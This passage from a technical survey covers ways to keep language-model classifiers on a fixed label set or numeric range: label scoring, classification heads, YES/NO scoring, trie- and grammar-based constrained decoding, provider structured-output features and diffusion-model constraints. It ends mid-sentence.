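They compared the scoring rules on 16 tests, with no solved examples in the prompts. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model, in percent:

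| Test | Plain probability | Averaged over tokens | Divided by neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| TREC (types of question) | 47.2 | 25.4 | 58.4 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (endings to a text) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, dividing by the neutral probability was best or tied for best on 63 to 87% of the tests. It does worse when an answer's general likelihood helps show whether it is right, because the division removes that information. The right answers in ARC Easy are often stock phrases, and many wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd in themselves because GPT-2 wrote them. The third exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where most of the models did no better than always giving the more common answer.

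Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense combine the two corrections. They average over the tokens, then divide by the same average for neutral inputs such as "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum". This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average macro-F1 from 54.2 to 63.5, and its score on Banking77 from 37.8 to 59.5.

Division without averaging did very badly on these tasks, scoring 15.4 on average and almost zero on Banking77. Short labels are much more probable than long ones when there is no input, so dividing by those probabilities penalized short labels so heavily that long ones were chosen regardless of the text. Holtzman and colleagues had not run into this problem, perhaps because their tests offered only a few options at a time.

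The combined correction lowered Llama's scores on AG News and SST-5, the two tasks with so few labels that the five solved examples covered them all. Corrections of this kind seem to help most when the prompt doesn't include the label names. When it does, the model can copy them, and a long name loses little probability because its later tokens are nearly certain.

### A confidence for every label

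Cook and Song's study from November 2026 supports this explanation. They tested eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks with 3 to 151 labels, and their prompts did list the labels. Accuracy was almost the same whichever formula they used. It averaged 72.3% for plain label scoring and 72.4% when the models wrote freely, excluding the two small Llama models. Ruling out invalid answers had little to gain because newer models rarely gave any: 0.22% of answers were invalid for the smallest Gemma 4 model and 0.01% for the largest.

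The method arranges the labels in a tree, where labels that start with the same tokens share a branch. In SST-5, "very positive" and "very negative" share the token "very" and then separate. The program follows every branch, records the probability of each token, and converts the totals into a probability for every label.

Many tokens in such a tree are forced, meaning that only one continuation leads to an allowed label. Cook and Song also tried scoring only the tokens where the branches divide. In the shipping example, "refund" can lead only to "refund-status", so the program can skip "-status":

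| Label | Whole label | Dividing tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| refund-status | 0.38 / 0.74 = 0.51 | 0.40 / 0.76 = 0.53 |
| shipping-cost | 0.21 / 0.74 = 0.28 | 0.21 / 0.76 = 0.28 |
| shipping-delay | 0.15 / 0.74 = 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.76 = 0.20 |

This cut the number of steps by 96% on Banking77 and by 92% on the task with 151 labels, with almost the same accuracy. Averaging over only the dividing tokens, rather than all tokens, also raised one Gemma model's accuracy from 51% to 71% when the answers were in JSON format.

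Label scoring's clearest advantage was its confidence values, which a developer can use to send doubtful cases to a person. Cook and Song measured the quality of these values with AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

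| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states a percentage after its answer | 72.2% | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Model picks from five levels of confidence | 72.3% | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Share of ten samples that agree | 72.4% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Label scoring, whole label | 72.3% | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Label scoring, average over dividing tokens | 72.3% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Label scoring with single letters as labels | 66.7% | 0.76 | 0.26 |

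Label scoring was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its probabilities should not be taken literally. They differed from the true accuracy by 22 percentage points on average, a calibration error of 0.22. Cook and Song expect that a small labeled sample would be enough to rescale them.

Single letters are the fastest option because the model can score every label in one step. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) uses letters rather than numbers because a number can need one step per digit. In Cook and Song's tests, using letters lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average, but by less than one point for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma. Smaller models seem to have more trouble matching a letter to its label, as OPT did on CommonsenseQA.

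### A new output layer

A developer can replace the layer of a generative model that scores the whole vocabulary with a classification head like BERT's. Kasa and colleagues mention a standard version of GPT-2 that classifies from the vector of the last token. Such a model needs only one pass and generates no text that might need repair.

A classification head needs training data because the new layer usually starts from random numbers, which don't reflect what the labels mean. In Bucher and Martini's tests, RoBERTa Large, a relative of BERT with 355 million parameters, improved quickly up to somewhere between 200 and 500 examples per task and then leveled off. With its full training data, it matched the human labels on 92% of news articles, while GPT-4 reached 87% with only a prompt.

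Those tasks had two or three labels, and a long list of labels needs far more examples. *Leveraging Text-to-Text Transformers as Classifier Chain for Few-Shot Multi-Label Classification* (Nguyen, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025) trained several models on an average of about eight examples per label. A smaller RoBERTa model with a classification head scored a macro-F1 of 34.8 out of 100 on EU laws with 21 topics, but only 7.0 on research abstracts with 53.

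### Reading only YES and NO

Nguyen and colleagues' own method keeps T5's vocabulary and ignores nearly all of it. The input contains the text followed by every candidate label, with a marker before each one. For every label in turn, the model answers YES or NO, and the program compares only those two tokens:

$$q(\text{YES}) = \frac{p(\text{YES})}{p(\text{YES}) + p(\text{NO})}$$

If YES has a probability of 0.03, NO has 0.01 and other tokens share the remaining 0.96, then $q(\text{YES})$ is 0.75. The model can't invent a topic like "shipping-issue" because it never writes topic names.

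The training took place in stages. GPT-4o first assigned topics to about 9,800 varied texts, which gave almost 64,000 different topics, and T5 learned to judge whether a topic fits a text. It then trained on the few examples from the actual task. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Method | EU laws (21 labels) | Research abstracts (53) | Reuters news (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with a classification head | 34.8 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
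| T5's encoder with a classification head | 11.9 | 5.7 | 56.6 |
| T5 with YES and NO | 56.4 | 42.6 | 57.7 |

Much of the method's performance comes from the general training. Without it, the average of three F1 measures fell from 78.8 to 55.2 on the Reuters news. The method is slow for long lists because each answer depends on the earlier ones. With eBay's 112 topics, the output would be 224 tokens long, half of them markers.

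Li and Wagle warn that training through a restricted softmax can let the label mass collapse. The loss depends only on the ratio between the labels' probabilities, so it is the same whether YES and NO have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 or of 0.0009 and 0.0001. Nobody would notice the collapse as long as the program compares only the allowed tokens, but a program that let the model write freely might get almost no valid answers. In their own training, they therefore penalize moving the label mass away from its original value.

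With that penalty, training raised accuracy on Banking77 from 22.2% to 60.5% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 69.0% to 75.2% for the 4-billion-parameter one. The training data included Banking77's kind of task but not JevBench's. On JevBench, the larger model's accuracy fell slightly, from 81.4% to 80.1%, although it reached 84.0% when only a small set of added weights was trained.

In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model without labeled answers. They let the model reason about a question, then trained it so that the probabilities at its first answer token, restricted to the option labels, matched those it reached after reasoning. On 10,938 questions, the trained model was 79.2% accurate, compared with 73.8% for the original model when it answered without reasoning and 79.5% when it reasoned first. The trained model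 takes about a tenth of a second to answer a typical question.

Its calibration error was only 0.015, but a restricted output does not guarantee good probabilities. Duan and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. In controlled tests, Jev often identified the most likely outcome but gave it far too high a probability.

### When the labels change

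With a classification head, renaming a label is trivial because the name exists only in a lookup table. Merging two labels is also easy if the model picks one class per input, since the program can add their probabilities. But a new label needs a new output and examples to train it, and splitting "shipping" into "shipping-cost" and "shipping-delay" also requires relabeling old examples. Li and Wagle add that a custom head must be retrained for every new base model, which is a real burden when better models appear every few months.

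Label scoring and the YES-and-NO method take the labels from the input, so a developer can add a topic by editing the list. Some classifiers that write no text also take their labels from the input. In the entailment approach, which Kasa and colleagues also tested, BERT takes the text together with a sentence such as "indicates positive sentiment" and predicts whether the two fit, which requires one pass per label. GLiClass, which *Releasing the Inner Jev* describes, takes the text and all the labels together and scores the labels in a single pass.

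However, a model can accept a new label and still use it poorly. Before Nguyen and colleagues' T5 had seen any examples from the three tasks, it could answer YES or NO for every topic. But its micro-F1, which counts every decision equally, was 42.4 on the EU laws and only 5.5 on the Reuters news. Training on a few examples per label raised the Reuters score to 84.8. A model fine-tuned on an old list may also remain biased toward the old names, and label scoring only rules out the ones that are no longer allowed.

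## How constrained decoding keeps an answer on the list

As the model generates each token of its answer, constrained decoding blocks every token that cannot lead to an allowed answer. It doesn't have to evaluate every label, as label scoring does, and it doesn't need the training that a classification head requires. In Kung and Peng's tests, it raised T0's accuracy from 34% to 51%.

### One token at a time

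Before the model reads any input, the software splits each label into tokens, adds an end marker and stores the results in a tree like the one Cook and Song use for label scoring. It then produces each answer in a loop, starting at the root of the tree:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software looks up which tokens can come next. These are the branches that leave the current point in the tree.
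3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It chooses a token, by greedy decoding or by sampling, and moves along that branch.
6. If the token is the end marker, the answer is complete. If not, the loop returns to step 1.

Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, combine steps 3 and 4 in one formula. With the input $x$ written out, it is

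$$p_c(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \frac{p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \in A(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})]}{Z}$$

$A$ is the set of tokens allowed after the ones written so far. The factor $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 for tokens in $A$ and 0 for all others, and $Z$ is the sum of the allowed tokens' original probabilities.

Suppose the labels are "positive" and "negative", each a single token, and the model is about to write its first token:

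| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71 |
| negative | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29 |
| The | 0.25 | 0 |
| all others | 0.05 | 0 |

The two labels keep their ratio of 5 to 2, and the probability of an off-label token is now exactly zero. (The discarded "The" might have begun "The review is negative", so the new figures need not match the model's overall judgement.)

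The software usually blocks invalid tokens before the softmax. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes setting the log-probability of each invalid token to minus infinity, which no prompt can do.

The blocking has to come before any other step that removes tokens. Softmax gives every allowed token some probability, so $Z$ is always positive. But if top-K sampling first discards all but the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and none of those 50 is allowed, blocking then leaves no tokens to choose from.

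### Labels that overlap

The set of allowed tokens changes as the answer grows. For the five labels of SST-5, if every word is one token, the tree is:

```
start
├── very
│   ├── positive ── end
│   └── negative ── end
├── positive ── end
├── neutral ─── end
└── negative ── end
```

At the start, the software allows "very", "positive", "neutral" and "negative". After "very" it allows only "positive" and "negative", so the model cannot write "very neutral". A list of allowed words without the tree would not prevent "very neutral". Similarly, a model that has learned the parts of eBay's tags can still combine them into a new tag.

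In the invented shipping example, "-status" is the only token allowed after "refund", so its probability there becomes 1, whatever probability the model assigned it. After "shipping", the software blocks "-issue" and leaves "-cost" and "-delay". Greedy decoding then writes "shipping-cost", which is valid, although "refund-status" is still the most probable full label.

One label can also be the beginning of another, like eBay's "Pickup-Availability" and "Pickup-Availability-Confirmation". After "Pickup-Availability", the software has to allow both the end marker and "-Confirmation", because always stopping there would rule out the longer label and leaving out the end marker would rule out the shorter one. If the model gives the end marker 0.60, "-Confirmation" 0.30 and other tokens 0.10, removing the other tokens raises the first two to 0.67 and 0.33. Xu and Bouyarmane handle the same case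 in a list of software tools that contains both "get" and "get_user".

When the model has written a complete label and no other label begins with it, the model can only write the end marker next. *GRAFT* (2026), which finds scientific papers by having a model write their identifiers, forces the end marker at that point.

A model may have several ways to end an answer. Some chat models end a turn with a special token, and in JSON a closing quotation mark can end the label, either alone or in one token with the closing brace. Cook and Song add up the probabilities of all these endings. Software that recognized only one of them could underestimate the probability that a label is finished and push the model toward a longer one.

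### Patterns and nested formats

A tree of labels produces one label per answer, but some of eBay's messages need several tags. To produce several, the software can allow a comma after each complete tag and then return to the root of the tree. The result is a *finite automaton*, a fixed number of states with rules for which character or token leads from one to the next.

An automaton stores only its current state, so the loop would allow the model to write "Pickup-Location" twice. To prevent repeats among 112 tags in any order, the automaton would need a separate state for each of the $2^{112}$ possible sets of tags already used. If the tags have to appear in alphabetical order, the automaton only needs to track the latest one.

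Finite automata can also describe patterns with too many valid strings to list, such as the digits and hyphens of a YYYY-MM-DD date. They can enforce numeric limits too, though with some complications.

Formats that can nest to any depth need more memory than a finite automaton has. In JSON, an object in curly braces can contain another object, which can contain a third, and every opening brace needs a closing one. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a web page whose components can contain other components. A finite automaton cannot keep track of an unlimited number of open braces.

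A *context-free grammar* can describe such formats. It is a set of rules that may refer to themselves, such as "a component has a name and a list of components". To enforce the rules, the software uses a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. It adds an item to the stack for each opening brace and removes the top item for each closing one, so the top item always shows which brace to close next. A JSON object with one label has a fixed depth, so it doesn't need a context-free grammar or a stack.

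The same definition of an allowed token covers lists, patterns and grammars. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, state it in a form equivalent to

$$A(w) = \{\, v \in V : wvz \in L \text{ for some text } z \,\}$$

Here $w$ is the text written so far, $V$ is the vocabulary and $L$ is the set of all valid answers. A token is allowed if $w$, followed by that token and some continuation $z$, which may be empty, is a valid answer.

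### Matching characters to tokens

Labels and grammars consist of characters, but a model writes tokens, whose boundaries may not match those of words or labels. Xu and Bouyarmane use the labels "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records". With a toy vocabulary, the model can write "medical" as one token, then "_bill", "_cod" or "_rec", and then the rest. A token may cover several characters of a label or start in the middle of a word. It may also run past the end of a label, and the software must then block it even though it begins correctly.

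The obvious method is to test every token in the vocabulary at every step. That means about 128,000 tests per step for Llama 3, 151,000 for Qwen models and 262,000 for Gemma 3.

For a short list of labels, the software can avoid this simply by running each label through the model's tokenizer once and building the tree from the resulting tokens, as in the SST-5 example. It then only has to read the branches to find the allowed tokens.

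The disadvantage is that the tree contains only one way to split each label into tokens. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, so a tree built from "positive" may block the " positive" that the model would otherwise write. The answer would still be valid, but the model would have to choose among tokens to which it assigned low probability. Cook and Song avoided a similar mismatch in their JSON tests by looking at three sample outputs from each model and copying the exact tokens that began its answer.

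Xu and Bouyarmane build the tree from characters instead, and work out in advance which tokens fit at each point. For this they use the Aho-Corasick algorithm, a method from 1975 that searches a text for many words in a single pass. The model's vocabulary serves as the search words and the label tree as the text. Preparing the vocabulary takes most of the time, so the total hardly depends on the number of labels:

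| Labels | Tree of tokens | Tree of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 ms | 31 ms |
| 1,000 | 37 ms | 35 ms |
| 10,000 | 369 ms | 52 ms |

The simple tree is faster to build for a list the size of eBay's, but the tree of characters is worth using when there are thousands of labels, especially if the list changes with every request.

Grammars make the matching harder because one token can span several parts of the format. A quotation mark and a closing brace often form a single token, which is allowed only if the text is inside a string, the string can end there, and the surrounding object is complete. Whether a token is allowed can therefore depend on items deep in the stack. Li and colleagues analyze all the possible stacks in advance and sort them into a limited number of classes, each with a precomputed list of allowed tokens. During decoding, the software classifies the current stack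 once per step, without testing individual tokens. For programming languages, this finds the allowed tokens up to 700 times faster than earlier methods, and for JSON up to 30 times faster. Preparing the lists can take a long time for complex grammars.

### What it costs

For a single request, the extra work at each step is negligible with current software. Xu and Bouyarmane compared their tree with two widely used general tools, using a list of 1,000 invented tool names and the model Qwen3-8B:

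| Software | Preparing the list | Finding the allowed tokens, per step |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 75 ms | 5.8 microseconds |
| LLGuidance | 3 ms | 85 microseconds |
| Tree of characters | 33 ms | 0.65 microseconds |

The model takes about 10 milliseconds per step, so even the slowest of the three adds less than 1%. The differences matter on a busy server, where the graphics processor handles many requests at once but each request needs its own list of allowed tokens. With 128 requests at a time, LLGuidance took 37% as long to find the allowed tokens as the model took to do its computation, compared with 8% for XGrammar and 0.1% for the tree.

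Constrained decoding can save time. With 256 requests at a time, the tree version completed 219 requests per second, compared with 104 for the same model without constraints. The constrained model stopped as soon as it had completed a name, after 3.2 tokens on average, while the unconstrained one wrote 8.7. XGrammar completed only 7.5 requests per second, but much of that gap comes from how vLLM, the serving software in the test, connects to it. Xu and Bouyarmane warn against expecting the same ratio elsewhere.

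These figures are much better than those of Galeone and colleagues, whose constrained runs were several times slower than ordinary ones. Speed depends on both the software and the format. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) found that Outlines, an early tool that turns each JSON format into a text pattern, took much longer to prepare than its competitors. It also warns that speed comparisons can favor less capable tools, because a tool that supports fewer formats mostly completes the short, simple ones, which any tool processes faster.

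*Vectorizing the Trie* reports that a simple program that follows a tree from point to point is too slow on the specialized chips that run large models.

### When the guarantee holds

How much the constraint contributes to validity depends on the model. Xu and Bouyarmane gave six models a list of labels and told them to write one of the labels and nothing else. These are the shares of valid answers for three of the models without a constraint:

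| Task | Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 42 | 96.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| MASSIVE (requests to a voice assistant) | 59 | 97.5% | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| Banking77 | 77 | 6.6% | 78.4% | 99.8% |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 150 | 10.4% | 77.4% | 99.6% |

With the tree, every share was 100%.

Without the constraint, 99.5% of Gemma's answers on TREC were valid when it answered directly, but only 36.6% were valid when it first wrote up to 300 tokens of reasoning. The label tree raised that share to 100%. The software applied the tree only to the final answer. Applying it from the first token would leave no room for reasoning.

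Among other conditions, the guarantee requires that the software can change the model's token probabilities, which is simple with an open model. If a company offers the model only over the internet, developers depend on the company's feature for constraining output.

The constraint must also be correct. If someone misspells "shipping-cost" as "shiping-cost" in the list, the model can write that label only with the typo, and the rest of the company's software won't recognize it.

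The token limit must also be long enough for the model to finish its answer. Constrained decoding ensures at every step that some valid answer is still possible, but if the limit stops the model after "shipping", the output is only the beginning of a label. With a plain list, the developer can easily prevent this by setting the limit to fit the longest label.

Open-ended formats don't limit an answer's length. JSON, for example, permits any amount of blank space between its parts, so a constraint that enforces only valid JSON won't stop a model from adding more. OpenAI's *structured outputs* guide warns that in "JSON mode", an older feature with only this constraint, a model that hasn't been told to write JSON may produce blank space until it reaches the token limit.

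### What the providers offer

OpenAI introduced its constrained decoding feature, Structured Outputs, in August 2024. The developer puts the label list in a JSON schema, which OpenAI converts into a grammar. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, GPT-4o with the feature matched the schema 100% of the time, while a GPT-4 model from June 2023 did so less than 40% of the time.

The new model, which OpenAI had also trained to understand schemas, made most of this improvement without enforcement, scoring 93%. Enforcement added the last seven points, which training alone could not guarantee. The test measured only whether the output fit the schema, and OpenAI notes that the values inside can still be wrong.

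OpenAI still offers the feature, for models from GPT-4o onward. A schema can contain up to 1,000 listed values. If a single field has more than 250 text values, those values can total no more than 15,000 characters. Fine-tuned models don't support some kinds of restriction, such as text patterns, but OpenAI does not name fixed lists among the unsupported kinds.

Anthropic followed with a test version in November 2025. By October 2026, the feature was generally available for Claude models from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.1. According to its *Structured outputs* documentation, Anthropic also compiles the schema into a grammar and stores it for 24 hours after the last use, so only the first request is slow. The grammar doesn't apply to the model's thinking, so Claude can reason freely before it writes a constrained answer. Anthropic also adds a prompt that explains the format, which Galeone and colleagues'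 constrained models didn't have.

Anthropic does not support schemas that refer to themselves, and it stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds. It does not publish a maximum number of labels, but Xu and Bouyarmane estimate a practical limit of around 200 for Anthropic and around 120 for Google's Gemini. If they are right, eBay's 112 topics would be just under Gemini's limit.

Google Cloud offers a response format for classification that limits the answer to one value from a list. Its *Structured output* page gives the example of a developer who wants only "positive" or "negative", without "good" and "bad" mixed in. Google has also extended JSON schemas to all the Gemini models it actively supports, as it announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Google Cloud's recommendations for schemas that are too complex include reducing the number of listed values.

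OpenAI and Anthropic return an error when a request includes an unsupported restriction, while Google Cloud may process the request and ignore the restriction. A developer could then believe that a rule is in force when it is not, so it is worth testing each restriction with an input likely to make the model break it.

Even with a supported list, a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal doesn't have to fit the schema. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. Anthropic marks them with a stop reason but returns the same status code as for a successful request, so software that checks only the status code would miss them. An open model with a label tree can't refuse unless the developer adds a label for refusals.

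Anthropic also does not guarantee that the output's capitalization will match the list's. If the list contains "Conversation topic 3", Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3", with no error or warning. A strict comparison would count this as an off-label output, which the feature is meant to prevent. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when they compare labels, and to avoid labels that differ only in case.

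### Models that do not write from left to right

The method described so far relies on knowing every token to the left of the next one. Diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream instead fill in several positions at once, choosing the token for each position independently within a round. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives an example of the resulting problem using two-character numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so the decimal point can go in either position, but a model that puts one in both writes "..", which is not a number.

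The same thing can happen with labels. Suppose "refund-status" and "shipping-cost" are the only labels, and a diffusion model fills both positions in one round. It gives "refund" and "shipping" 0.5 each in the first position, and "-status" 0.6 and "-cost" 0.4 in the second:

| Combination | Probability | In the label set? | After restricting to whole labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund-status | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | yes | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
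| shipping-cost | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | yes | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 |
| refund-cost | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | no | 0 |
| shipping-status | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | no | 0 |

Blocking tokens separately in each position would not help. All four tokens occur in some label, so none would be blocked, and half of the answers would still be invalid. The software has to restrict which tokens can be combined, as in the last column.

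Dang and Ermon do this for any constraint that a finite automaton can describe, without listing every combination. For each position and each state of the automaton, their method adds up the probability of all the ways to reach a valid ending from there. It then uses these totals to choose tokens that fit together. The method can handle many positions in parallel by splitting the text into halves, then quarters and so on, so 256 tokens take about 8 levels of splitting instead of 256 sequential steps.

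On BFCL-Live, which tests whether models write correct calls to other software, this method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Dream model from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding. With sampling, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. The method added less than 5% to the running time.

Grammars are harder to enforce, and the methods for them are less certain to succeed. An earlier method checked each new token by assuming that every gap to its left could hold any number of tokens. In C code, it could therefore accept the closing bracket of a "for" statement when only one empty position remained inside the brackets. The statement needs at least two semicolons there, so no valid program was possible after that.

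*Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks each token the model proposes against ten different texts of the right length. It makes these texts by filling the gaps before the token with the model's own predictions, and accepts the token if at least one of them can still become valid. After five rejections in a row, it goes back to the last text that passed and continues from there.

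They tested four diffusion models on 272 tasks that asked for JSON in a given schema:

| Method | Valid outputs, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.4–89.9% |
| Earlier method | 92.1–94.9% |
| Forcing the model to write from left to right | 94.9–96.9% |
| Lookahead | 99.0–99.7% |

Forcing the usual order makes ordinary constrained decoding possible, but these models don't normally generate text that way. In one C++ example, Dream repeated the same "if" statement until it ran out of space. The lookahead method also fell short of 100%, especially on Java programs, where valid answers sometimes needed more than the 256 tokens available.

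## Keeping numbers within a range

Some tasks ask for a number, such as a rating from 1 to 5. A range like this is harder to enforce than a list of 112 topics, though it looks simpler, because a model writes numbers digit by digit, and whether a digit is allowed depends on the ones before it. For example, "5" is a valid rating, but adding a second "5" makes it 55.

### T5's 21 numbers

Raffel and colleagues faced this problem with STS-B, a task that involves scoring how similar two sentences are on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the human scores were in steps of 0.2, so they rounded every score to the nearest step and wrote it as text. For example, 2.57 became "2.6". This turned the range into a set of 21 labels. The rounding changed scores by at most 0.1 and left most of them unchanged.

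For T5, any number from 1 to 5 counted as a prediction, even one like "2.57" that never appeared in the training answers. Any other output counted as wrong, so "5.2" would have been treated the same as "hamburger", even if the right score was 5.

The training loss does not depend on how far a wrong number is from the right one. If the right answer is "2.6", the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to "2.6", so it is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to "2.4" or "5.0". The model has to learn from the examples that 2.4 is a smaller error than 5.0.

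### From a range to a pattern

Constrained decoding can enforce a range if the software first converts it into a pattern of characters. For whole numbers from 0 to 100, the pattern is

```
100|[1-9]?[0-9]
```

The bar means "or", square brackets stand for one character from the given range, and the question mark makes the character before it optional. The pattern therefore matches either "100" or one or two digits without a leading zero. At each point, it allows these characters:

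| Written so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| nothing | any digit |
| 0 | end |
| 1 | any digit, or end |
| 10 | 0, or end |
| 100 | end |
| 5 | any digit, or end |
| 50 | end |

The same characters can follow "1" and "5", but "10" can be followed by another "0" to make "100", while no digit can follow "50". A list of all 101 numbers would have the same effect, but the pattern is shorter and stays short for large ranges.

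Ranges with less round limits need patterns with more parts. The *GBNF Guide* documents the constraint format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models. Its pattern for an age from 0 to 150 allows one digit, two digits, or a "1" followed by either 00 to 49 or 50.

If one decimal place is allowed, the pattern for the range from 1 to 5 becomes `[1-4](\.[0-9])?|5(\.0)?`, because any digit can follow "4." but only a zero can follow "5.". Without a limit on decimal places, a model could keep writing digits forever. The llama.cpp change log *JSON schema conversion* gives the example of a model writing one third as 0.333..., which is why the developers capped the length of numbers. The JSON Schema standard also accepts exponents, as in 2.99792458e8, so a pattern that checked only the digits before the "e" would accept "4e2", which is 400.

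The order of the digits reverses for negative numbers, so −12 is above a minimum of −13 and −14 is below it. *to-regex-range*, a small library that converts ranges into patterns, turns −10 to −1 into `-[1-9]|-10`. Such conversions are easy to get wrong. The log of *json: support integer minimum, maximum*, the change that added whole-number ranges to llama.cpp, lists separate fixes for a minimum of zero, a negative maximum and a negative minimum with more than one digit.

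The software also has to account for how numbers are split into tokens. Some vocabularies have a single token for a number such as "150", while others split it into digits. For the range from 0 to 100, the software has to block "150" as a first token and "50" after a "1", but allow "00" after a "1".

### A limit that turns into a hint

Some model APIs do not enforce numeric limits. As of October 2026, Anthropic's API returns an error for any schema that contains a minimum, a maximum or a required multiple.

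Developers who use Anthropic's helper libraries may never see that error, because most of the helpers move the limit into the field's description before they send the request. A field with a minimum of 100 becomes a plain whole number with "{minimum: 100}" in its description. Claude can read the description, but nothing blocks it from writing 99.

Some helpers then check the answer against the original limits. This detects a 99 but does not prevent it, so the developer still has to decide how to handle it. The recommended method in Python makes this check, as does the TypeScript helper for schemas written with the Zod library. The TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas moves the limit into the description and never checks the answer, so a 99 reaches the rest of the software without warning. The Java library normally rejects the unsupported limit before sending anything.

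For a short scale, a developer can easily get around the problem by replacing "minimum 1, maximum 5" with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, because Anthropic does enforce fixed lists and the values can be numbers. Even the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 should fit if Xu and Bouyarmane's estimate of about 200 values is right.

There are few published figures on how often models break a numeric limit stated in words. Raffel and colleagues give no rate for T5's similarity scores. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, none of the 25 failures was a rating beyond the end of the five-point scale, but the points had names rather than numbers. The closest recent evidence is Verma's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes exceeded limits on text length. Counting characters is much harder for a model than staying between 1 and 5, so that finding probably overstates the risk for a simple rating.

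### What other software enforces

Support for numeric limits varies a great deal:

| Software | Minimum and maximum | Multiples | If a limit is unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard models | yes | yes | error |
| OpenAI, fine-tuned models | no | no | error |
| Anthropic | no | no | error, or moved into the description by a helper |
| Google, Gemini API | yes | not listed | not stated |
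| Google Cloud | yes | not listed | ignored |
| llama.cpp | whole numbers only | not listed | ignored |

OpenAI does not support ranges for fine-tuned models, so a developer who trains a model to predict scores, as Raffel and colleagues did, cannot set one. A fixed list of scores should still work. OpenAI's standard models also support multiples, so a schema can describe T5's 21 scores directly with a minimum of 1, a maximum of 5 and a multiple of 0.2.

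Google added `minimum` and `maximum` to the Gemini API, but its Gemini documentation still advises developers to validate the values themselves. Google Cloud accepts only text in fixed lists, so a rating chosen from a list comes back as the text "4", not as a number. It also warns that a request can fail if its schema has many numbers with limits, because the schema can become too complex.

llama.cpp can silently drop a limit on a number. In one example from its guide, a schema requires an age to be a positive number. Because the schema allows decimals, llama.cpp ignores the limit and produces a pattern that still permits a minus sign. llama.cpp also doesn't show the schema to the model, so the limit reaches the model only if the developer repeats it in the prompt.

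Software that does support a limit can enforce the wrong one. dottxt's *JSON Schema Structured Generation Comparison* (2026) tested version 0.1.29 of XGrammar in January 2026 and found errors in both directions:

| Limit in the schema | Number | Should be | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 5.3 | 5.29 | blocked | allowed |
| below 5.3 | 5.3 | blocked | allowed |
| at most 5.3 | −0.3 | allowed | blocked |
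| whole number, at least −13 | −12 | allowed | blocked |
| whole multiple of 5 | 11 | blocked | allowed |

Checking the output afterwards would catch the 5.29. It might not catch the error of blocking −12, because the model then has to write some other number, which may well be in the range. dottxt had an interest in the result because it makes a competing tool, which passed all the tests of minimums and maximums. But it published the schema and input behind each of these errors, so anyone can check them. Newer versions of XGrammar may have fixed them. The source code of LLGuidance 0.7.7, another open tool, refers to functions for both whole-number and decimal ranges.

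### What each remedy does to the error

Unlike a topic label, a number can be nearly right, so it matters how a remedy changes an out-of-range answer. Patterns can change it badly. Suppose a model using greedy decoding is about to write "150" one digit at a time, under a pattern that allows only numbers from 0 to 100. The pattern allows the "1" and the "5", then blocks the "0" and ends the number, so the answer is 15.

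*Clipping* moves an out-of-range number to the nearest limit after the model has finished. These are the results of the two methods for four answers that a model might have written without a constraint:

| Unconstrained answer | With the pattern | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 100 |
| 1000 | 100 | 100 |
| 72.5 | 72 | 72.5 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

If the right answer is 95, clipping reduces the error of "150" from 55 to 5, while the pattern increases it to 80. In general, for a range from $a$ to $b$,

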